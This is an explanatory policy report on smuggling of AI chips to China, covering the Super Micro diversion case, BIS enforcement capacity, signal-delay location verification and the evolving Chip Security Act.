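In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, executive and board member of Super Micro, a US server builder. According to Fortune (2026), Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was the company's general manager in Taiwan, and prosecutors described Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun as a "fixer". Prosecutors did not accuse Super Micro of wrongdoing.

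The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges false documents, complicated shipping routes and the deception of inspectors. If the allegations are true, the scheme defeated both of BIS's main ways of checking on chips. The case is also in tension with the "high" rating for on-site inspections. Avellar and Grunewald do discuss the case, however, and recommend stricter checks in response.

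According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the alleged conspiracy involved $2.5 billion of servers sent through front companies in Southeast Asia. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages suggest that more than half of the servers went there.

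Sun has since pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's October report, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes as a Chinese electronics executive. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao conspired with Liaw and Chang. Some of the servers were allegedly meant for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and for its customers.

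Comparing the servers' power needs with Thailand's data center capacity might have raised suspicion without a site visit. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reporting that a Bangkok firm received at least about $2.5 billion of the servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. BIS did notice something, because it put shipments to the intermediary on hold long before the charges became public.

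Nvidia separately audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000. With 37% of the chips unaccounted for, checking ten serial numbers drawn at random from the import records would have had a 99% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

A gap in a count doesn't prove smuggling. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia was also checking on its own customer, so an independent count would be more convincing.

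### BIS's officers and budget

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, the latest official total. The checks covered everything the agency controls, so AI chips were only part of the work. Officers made 1,786 checks after shipment and only 54 before a license decision. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or more than 500 for every pre-license check.

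Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the visits. Axios (2025) reported in June that BIS had 12 of these officers abroad. If that number held all year, each made about 135 visits, or more than two a week, and also had to write them up. A thorough count of the chips in a large data center could easily take all the time an officer has for visits in a week.

The number has since risen to 25, and BIS wants more than 65, according to an analysis of its budget request on the legal news site Mondaq. BIS requested $450 million for 2027, nearly double its fiscal year 2026 budget of $235 million, a figure given in another Mondaq article. It would also hire 290 enforcement agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, an official says in the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls,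 Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

The second Mondaq article says the request is for 1,077 additional positions, whereas Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg say BIS is seeking 1,077 positions. The figure is more likely the total, because GAO, the government's audit office, counted 585 funded positions in 2024, and the increases that BIS itemized come to about 425.

More officers could make more visits, but specialists would still choose the targets by hand. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one year at a time.

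### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. Estimates combine evidence from court cases, journalism and trade statistics. Some are given as a number of chips and others in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power there. The estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million and excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent.

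Epoch AI used two approaches to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled. It first added up reported diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced the total to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guessed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

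In the second approach, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The middle figure was 700,000 chips. The similarity of the two results is encouraging, but the methods aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

Two earlier estimates fall within the same broad range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

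In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a higher figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They used the firm's commercial model of where AI chips are made and sent, and gave no range.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains part of the reasoning. Factories ship many more chips than SemiAnalysis can find in data centers outside China. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are also 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Much of that gap can arise because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers.

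Prices are better evidence, because servers recorded as coming from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz of Epoch AI found a similar mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, which recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

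| Estimate | Period | Amount | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Number of sellers times sales per seller |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS estimate extended to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Reported diversions combined with sales in China |
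| Patel and colleagues | Published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Model of chip production and destinations |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) roughly equates 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. But newer chips do more work per watt, and the SemiAnalysis figure probably includes chips smuggled in 2026. The two estimates may be closer than they first appear.

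Even the lowest estimate in Epoch AI's range is large compared with what BIS can inspect. The uncertainty also makes enforcement hard to judge, because a rise in known cases could mean more smuggling or better detection.

### Private auditors and paid informants

Avellar and Grunewald would let private auditors do much of the checking. BIS would accredit firms to review shipping documents, inspect data centers and run video checks, so its own officers could concentrate on the worst cases. No such accreditation exists yet. A private auditor also has no right to enter a foreign data center, so the exporter's contract or BIS's license would have to require access.

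Auditors could add capacity faster than a government hiring program could. But they would have a conflict of interest if the companies they inspected chose and paid them, because a strict auditor might lose clients. BIS could counter this by assigning auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections and withdrawing accreditation from any firm that approved a false count. That would still require government staff, but fewer than if BIS did every inspection itself.

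The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for information about illegal exports. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026. Rocco writes in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a companion bill in April 2026. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed House approval and the president's signature.

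*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a bill that would require BIS to set up a secure site for tips and protect informants' identities. A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, and the informant would have to receive updates every 30 days. The bill would also forbid retaliation.

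Under the bill, an informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. In 2025, BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting chip design tools to restricted Chinese parties. The award for a fine of that size could be $9.5 million to $28.5 million. Fines would fund the awards and the program's costs, with no new appropriation.

A warehouse worker or sales manager may know that a delivery is false even when the documents look correct and inspectors find nothing wrong. But rewarding informants with a share of the fine works best against companies that can pay. If a foreign front company closes before BIS collects the fine, the informant gets nothing. Even in a successful case, the informant could wait years for the money.

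## Finding a chip's location from signal delay

Measuring signal delay could show roughly where a chip is now without a visit, whereas an inspection shows only where it was on the day of the visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server.

Locating exported chips by signal delay comes closer to real-time monitoring than any other method. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and not invasive. They also class it as novel, because export control agencies don't use it yet.

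Using signal delay to locate computers is an older idea than the chip controls. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes a way to check a website server's claimed location by timing signals to it from three computers that surround that location. In April 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined the idea for AI chips and also considered satellite positioning. GPS can locate a phone to within a few meters, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and cheap equipment can imitate them.

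### A check, step by step

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key, different for every chip, into the silicon.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number, and the signature goes back to the landmark.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
5. It converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

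The number must be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature ties the answer to one particular chip. The landmark checks the signature with a matching public key, which does not help anyone forge one.

Signing a challenge in this way is part of attestation, the process by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software to someone elsewhere. Nvidia built attestation into its chips for a different purpose, which was to let cloud customers confirm that their data were running on genuine, properly configured hardware. As Ansari describes it, the H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and starts up only with firmware that carries a valid signature. (Firmware is the basic software that runs a device.)

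An AI chip usually can't contact a landmark directly, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay the messages. That processor must not be able to produce the chip's signature itself. Any time the processor or the chip spends handling the messages is counted as travel time, so 2 ms of processing can add up to 200 km to the chip's apparent distance.

AI servers often hold eight chips, and a monitor would want to identify each of them. In April 2026, Ansari said Nvidia's secure mode could not cover work spread over several chips. That limit has since eased. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes how to attest all the H100s in a server and the switches that connect them, and Intel (2026) lists multi-chip attestation for the H100 as a feature of its own verification service.

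The chip could also start the exchange. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device that would measure its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself. It could then certify only that it was in a permitted area, so the owner would not have to disclose even an approximate location. This would require hardware that is better protected than today's chips.

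### From delay to distance

The landmark needs only one formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal traveling out and back. (IAPS starts from the one-way time, so its version has no division.) Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 km of distance. In a vacuum, light travels about 300,000 km per second, so each millisecond allows 150 km.

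The vacuum figure gives the stricter guarantee, since no equipment can send a signal faster. The fiber figure produces a smaller circle on the map, but it is reliable only if the signal went through fiber, because radio and laser links can be faster.

Suppose a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, buys H100s, and a landmark server in Singapore checks their location. The nearest large Chinese territory is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

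| Round-trip time | Limit in fiber | Limit in a vacuum | Is Hainan ruled out? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only by the fiber limit |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

If a chip replies within 5 ms, it can't be in China. If the reply takes 30 ms, even the smaller circle includes Hainan, Hong Kong and Guangzhou. It also includes all of Malaysia, so the chip may have gone to Guangzhou or may still be in Johor with a poor connection.

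A second landmark narrows the area. Suppose another chip answers the Singapore landmark in 5 ms and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 2 ms. The fiber figure puts the chip within 500 km of Singapore and 200 km of Kuala Lumpur. The cities are about 300 km apart, so the chip isn't in Singapore, but it could still be across the Strait of Malacca in Sumatra.

Some systems also calculate a chip's most likely position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a method that searches for the location that best fits the distances from several landmarks. This estimate can be useful to an investigator, but the true location may be some distance away. For export controls, it is often enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which is easier than finding its exact location.

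### Why a slow reply proves little

Many things can delay a signal. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions cables that go around mountains, congestion, and the equipment inside a data center. GeoComply sells location technology and supports making these checks mandatory. The 2016 work on web servers cites a typical extra delay of about 5 ms at the edge of the network. Five extra milliseconds of round-trip time make a chip seem 500 km farther away than it is.

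Internet routes can also be much longer than the direct distance. In one IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, traveled 11,050 km and passed through Stockholm twice. In IAPS's data, the average round trip took about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far.

A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near, but a slow reply could come from a chip that is near or far. Deliberately slowing a chip's replies may mislead a system that estimates the chip's most likely position, but it can't help the chip pass a test that requires a fast reply.

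The choice between the two speeds can determine whether an honest owner passes the location check. In an IAPS example, a signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to reach a landmark in Osaka. At the speed of light in fiber, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At the vacuum speed, the limit grows to about 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai, so the owner would fail the check even though the chip is in Tokyo.

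IAPS often found this problem in experiments with real delays. It thought the vacuum limit might fail to clear properly located chips in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example, so the stricter guarantee is practical only with more landmarks.

In the same example, a signal from a chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 ms to reach Osaka, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away by fiber, though the cities are only about 1,400 km apart. The measurement gives officials a reason to ask why a chip registered in Tokyo responds so slowly, but it can't show that the chip is in Shanghai.

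Repeating measurements reduces the effect of some delays. An unsigned technical proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row, keeping the fastest, and flagging a chip only if suspicious results continue over hours or days.

If officials tested 100,000 chips every day and temporary network congestion caused 1% of properly located chips to fail, they would have 1,000 false alarms a day. If they waited for three failures in a row, and the failures were independent, they would have about one false alarm every ten days. But chips in the same data center share a connection, so they will tend to fail together. If that connection always takes a roundabout route, all of them will fail every time, and officials will need a closer landmark.

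### Tests so far

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype for the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as its landmarks. Neither account gives the number of chips or the size of the errors. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but much weaker evidence of how often the check would be wrong across thousands of data centers.

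*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a related test in more detail. The researchers used public internet measurement services, instead of dedicated landmarks, to time signals to a cloud GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI). They then checked which locations were physically compatible with the timings. The timings ruled out 9 of 11 false data center locations spread around the world and were consistent with the true one.

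The test could not rule out two false locations, even though it aimed only to tell apart sites on a global map. It used a single true site, so 9 out of 11 isn't a general success rate. Results might have been better for a GPU closer to the measurement points and worse for one in a poorly connected region.

The researchers received replies from 169 measurement points. One recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, although its registered location was far from the GPU. No signal could have covered that distance in the time, so the registered location must have been wrong. Trusting every measurement would have placed the GPU within 150 km of that wrong location, so the researchers looked for the position that fit the most measurements and discarded the outlier. An official system would have to know exactly where its measurement points are or similarly tolerate a few errors.

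Larger studies of ordinary computers suggest much better accuracy is possible. The unsigned proposal cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers. A 2024 study achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks, so Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected smuggling begins, would need its own tests.

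### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service for monitoring large numbers of its GPUs. A data center operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator can view them on a dashboard.

Nvidia presented the service mainly as a way to keep expensive equipment running. Reuters reported that the service could also help detect smuggling, because delays in communication with Nvidia's servers would indicate where a GPU was. PC Guide says the estimate would be about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up a location from an internet address and can usually identify a country but not a building. PC Gamer explains that the feature was due to arrive first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, because Blackwell chips have stronger security and attestation.

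Nvidia stressed that the service had no kill switch, backdoor or hardware tracking technology, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*. This is consistent with the Reuters report, because software can estimate a location from network delays without tracking hardware.

The service became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, as Pinkston (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*, reports. It is free, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can inspect it. The agent can read a server's data but not change its configuration. According to Nvidia, operators can follow:

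- how heavily they use each GPU and its memory
- hardware errors and signs of failing parts
- connections between GPUs
- versions of drivers and firmware, and whether anyone has altered the firmware

The release did not settle whether location checks were ready. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described Nvidia as developing that technology.

The readings go to the operator and to Nvidia. None of these accounts describes an automatic report to BIS, so the agency would have to ask one of the companies for the information. Readings that placed a customer's GPUs in China would be a red flag for Nvidia on any further order from that customer.

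The larger weakness is that operators can decline to install the software. An honest operator may welcome evidence that its GPUs are where they should be, but a smuggler will not install it, so TechSpot doubts that an opt-in service can do much against smuggling. Congress has considered making location checks compulsory.

### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite the 2024 IAPS report for these figures, but the report's own estimate was lower, at less than $1 million to set up the entire system and run it for several years.

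Most of the difference comes from the landmarks. In 2024, IAPS expected to need several dozen at most. It tentatively estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year after that. According to Transformer, IAPS later estimated 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Multiplying those figures gives exactly the range in Avellar and Grunewald.

The smaller network might be enough to show that chips in places as distant as Brazil or Western Europe are not in China. Chips closer to restricted countries need landmarks nearer to them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that fewer than 500 landmarks would provide good accuracy worldwide. The system's operator could rent servers from cloud companies instead of building a network.

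Even $12.5 million is about 5% of BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to set up the landmarks. The estimates cover firmware and servers but not the people who would investigate failed checks. If thousands of chips failed because of bad connections, the investigations could easily cost more than the landmarks.

### Chips that don't answer

Landmarks can't reach a chip that is off the network, so the method provides no information about chips that are in transit from the factory to the data center, in storage, or kept offline by their owners. A shipment can therefore disappear before its first check.

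Suppose the chips in Johor pass a check on Monday morning, the owner removes them that afternoon, and by Thursday they are running in Shenzhen. If the new owner blocks their contact with the landmarks, officials will see that the chips stopped responding after Monday but not that they are in China.

Detecting that a chip has stopped responding could still be valuable. GeoComply cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used chips that had passed inspection in data centers outside China. Workers then allegedly dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. An inspector who had approved the site would have had no reason to return the following week, but a daily check would have shown that the chips were no longer responding and could have prompted a second inspection.

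A chip may also fail to respond because it is broken, kept as a spare, or behind a firewall that blocks unfamiliar messages. The unsigned proposal would require owners to configure their networks for the checks and to report when they sold or retired a chip. Officials would still need a register of chips, as they would for return requests, to notice that a chip had never been connected.

The measurement takes a fraction of a second, so the age of the information depends on how often someone runs the check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could periodically ask exporters or end users to start one. If BIS asked once a month, its information could be a month old, and the owner could move or use the chips freely between checks. Automatic daily checks would give much more current information, if someone at BIS or the chip maker looked at the results.

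### Borders and older chips

Distance limits work best where forbidden territory is far away. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. At the speed of signals in fiber, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a reply in less than 1 ms to rule out the chip being in Kaliningrad. Ordinary delays in a data center could easily take that long.

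More landmarks near the border would help. The unsigned proposal recommends especially dense coverage around Taiwan and South Korea. For the hardest sites, it suggests adding satellite signals that carry proof of their origin, but the data center would have to install an antenna.

A chip can also change hands without moving far enough to affect its signal delay. If a company in Kuala Lumpur sells a server to another company across the street, the delay may stay the same, even though the sale is an in-country transfer and may need a license. A change in a chip's usual delay can be a clue that it has moved, as IAPS notes, but a change in the network can also alter the delay.

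NVIDIA's *Attestation* requires an H100 or a later GPU that supports its secure mode, so this system can't check older chips such as the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. But BIS controls the A100, because its TPP of 4,992 is just above the main threshold of 4,800 in the export rules.

Even on newer chips, someone has to install the firmware. Owners of smuggled H100s already in China will probably never install it unless other software they want depends on it. Location checks can therefore do more to protect future exports than to find chips already missing.

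### Keeping the key and the landmarks secure

All these calculations assume that only the chip can produce its signature. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another device could answer in its place, and the landmark would measure the distance to that device. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security issue. They expect location checks strong enough for agreements between states would need new chips or a secure processor alongside the existing ones.

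How serious this is depends on the opponent. Nvidia places the key inside the chip, and removing it would take highly specialized tools, which should stop most resellers. A government laboratory that has the chip is a much stronger opponent, and Ansari finds that commercial attestation still falls well short of the security needed against such a laboratory, though the gap is narrowing.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype correctly identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. The approach would remove the need to protect a key if it also works for large numbers of nearly identical GPUs and over years of wear, which small tests can't establish.

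The landmarks also need protection, because anyone who controlled one could report false times. IAPS cites research in which manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. In Southeast Asia, an error that large could place a chip in the wrong country. Landmarks can test one another by exchanging signals, since the distances between them are known, and a good system can tolerate a few that give false results.

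GeoComply writes that it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. This is true if the distance limit is based on the speed of light in a vacuum and the key and landmarks are secure. A limit based on the usual speed of internet traffic is less reliable, because some connections are much faster than usual. IAPS concluded that a determined and well-equipped opponent could sometimes defeat the method, but still recommended it to catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the others.

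That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating, which is also meant to cover state-linked buyers. They also list several of the same weaknesses. The rating seems more reasonable for a system with secure keys, many landmarks and a complete register of chips than for the current rudimentary version.

### The user may be somewhere else

Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using the chip. If a company in Shenzhen rented the H100s in Johor over the internet, the chips would still respond to signals from Singapore within 5 ms, as they would for a customer in Kuala Lumpur.

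Supporters see this as an advantage for privacy. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing with the chip. The unsigned proposal therefore leaves the use of cloud chips in permitted countries to other forms of enforcement. If location checks made smuggling harder, Chinese companies would have more reason to rent chips abroad, and those chips could all pass the checks.

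## Proposals to make location checks compulsory

Some members of Congress want to make tracking a condition of export because smugglers can decline to install Nvidia's monitoring software. Their main proposal, the Chip Security Act, was part of the annual defense bill by December 9, 2026, when the House was close to a vote. The sponsors first proposed location checks on every exported AI chip. Over the next year, they changed the requirement so that audits or written assurances could also satisfy it.

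### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 8, 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, followed with a House version a week later, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The bill covered chips classified under 3A090 and computers under 4A090. It also covered some related entries ending in ".z", which are for goods with a different main classification that meet the same performance thresholds. Because the bill referred to the control list instead of naming products, its coverage would change whenever BIS revised a threshold.

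Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on these products. A chip would need one before it was exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would need one only if they changed hands or crossed a border again.

The bill did not define location verification. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the Secretary would choose from techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Timing a chip's signed replies was the obvious candidate, since it works on the H100 and doesn't require a site visit.

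Companies with an export license or other authorization would also have to report suspected diversion. For example, if a supplier licensed to send 1,000 H100s to a data center in Johor later learned that 50 of them were in Kuala Lumpur, it would have to tell BIS promptly. It would also have to report if the chips stayed in Johor but another company had taken them over, or if someone had altered the firmware to falsify their location.

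This duty applied only if the supplier obtained "credible information", and the bill didn't require suppliers to look for it. A chip's failure to respond might not have counted as credible information.

The Commerce and Defense Departments would then have a year to study further mechanisms. The study would have to cover ways to prevent tampering, verify what kind of work a chip was doing, and "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For each method, officials would estimate its cost, its effect on performance, the risk of new security flaws and what an opponent would have to spend to defeat it. The Secretary would have two more years to require any mechanism that seemed appropriate.

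The bill as introduced did not mention kill switches. But its reference to modifying a stolen chip's functionality could well cover shutting the chip down, so fears of a kill switch had some basis in the text.

### From location checks to a choice of methods

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, replaces "180 days" with "one year" and "outfitted with" with "secured by". The second change leaves more room for protection outside the chip. In August, Huizenga's office drafted an amendment that would have attached the bill to the previous year's defense bill, but the proposal was still waiting for a committee vote the following spring.

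The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Super Micro charges, which prosecutors had announced a week earlier, gave the effort new urgency.

The committee's text dropped the requirement to find a chip's location and called instead for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether the chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms.

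Huizenga offered another version in June 2026 as an amendment to the new defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It covers only products designed or marketed for data centers and excludes ordinary processors and network switches. It defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo and any others that the Secretary adds.

Under that definition, a check could succeed and still miss a violation. If a Malaysian buyer sold its H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company, the sale would need a license because of the headquarters test, but the chips would never reach a destination of concern.

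| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Same as the committee's version |
| Reports to BIS | When a license holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | When a mechanism fails to rule out diversion, or there is evidence of tampering | Same trigger, but Commerce may leave the duty out |
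| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Mechanisms the study supports | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The reporting duty changed the most. The committee's version would have required a report when a chip stopped responding, once the company had been given reasonable time to repair the mechanism. This would have addressed one of the main weaknesses of signal checks, which is that a smuggler can take a chip off the network. Under Huizenga's June amendment, the final rule "may include" the duty, so Commerce could decide not to require those reports.

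In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman criticizes the longer deadlines and assumes that the chip industry lobbied for them. Rehman has no legal training and says the post isn't deeply researched, but its quotations from the two versions of the bill support the point about timing. If officials took all the time allowed, better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill became law.

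### What the government would learn

The June amendment names three methods and lets the Secretary approve others that could show "with significant confidence" that a chip had not been diverted.

| Method | Source of the information | How often |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | Someone who visits the approved site | "Periodic", with no interval given |
| Attestation | A US company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | "Periodic", with no interval given |
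| Signal check | The chip's replies to a trusted landmark server | Not stated |

The verification method Commerce chose would largely determine how current its information was. Its latest data could be almost a year old with yearly audits, but no more than a day old with daily signal checks.

Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The word "periodic" would allow surprise visits but doesn't require them.

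Attestation would suit large American cloud companies. To use it, a company must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A US company that runs its own data center in Malaysia might therefore satisfy the law without new firmware by confirming that every chip was accounted for. It would face US penalties for a false statement, so its confirmation should be more reliable than an unknown reseller's. But BIS would still rely on the operator's own count, as it does with Data Center VEU reports.

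Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept attestations from a US cloud company in Norway and require daily signal checks from a new operator in Malaysia. This would concentrate effort where diversion is most likely but give smugglers a reason to buy through places with lighter requirements.

The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States. A smuggler who ordered servers for an American address and then secretly shipped them abroad could therefore get chips that had no security mechanism. If Nvidia put location checks into the firmware of every chip it sold, the checks might still work on the smuggled chips, but an audit of foreign data centers would not find those chips.

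All the versions would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, and the case for that is strong, because signal checks and return requests both depend on it.

### Kill switches

Nothing in Huizenga's June amendment "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would make a chip work only in permitted places. The same clause applies to anything else that may hinder a chip's functions, to location checks that would need physical changes to hardware, and to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

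The amendment wouldn't oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the department from doing so, and it leaves Commerce's other export control powers in place. However, the sponsors dropped the parts of the original study on changing the functionality of stolen chips and verifying workloads. A future Secretary could still study these under a general heading for other methods, but a kill switch looks considerably less likely than it did under the 2025 text.

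### Into the annual defense bill

Supporters tried to attach the proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, because Congress reliably passes it. *Tech* (2026), a news item reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported on July 15 that the Chip Security Act would be in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of the bill. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip exports to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act, which would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

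The Senate did not take up the package that week. On July 14, Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war in Iran and the bill's cost. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could still compare it only with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

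On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the three chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's approval.

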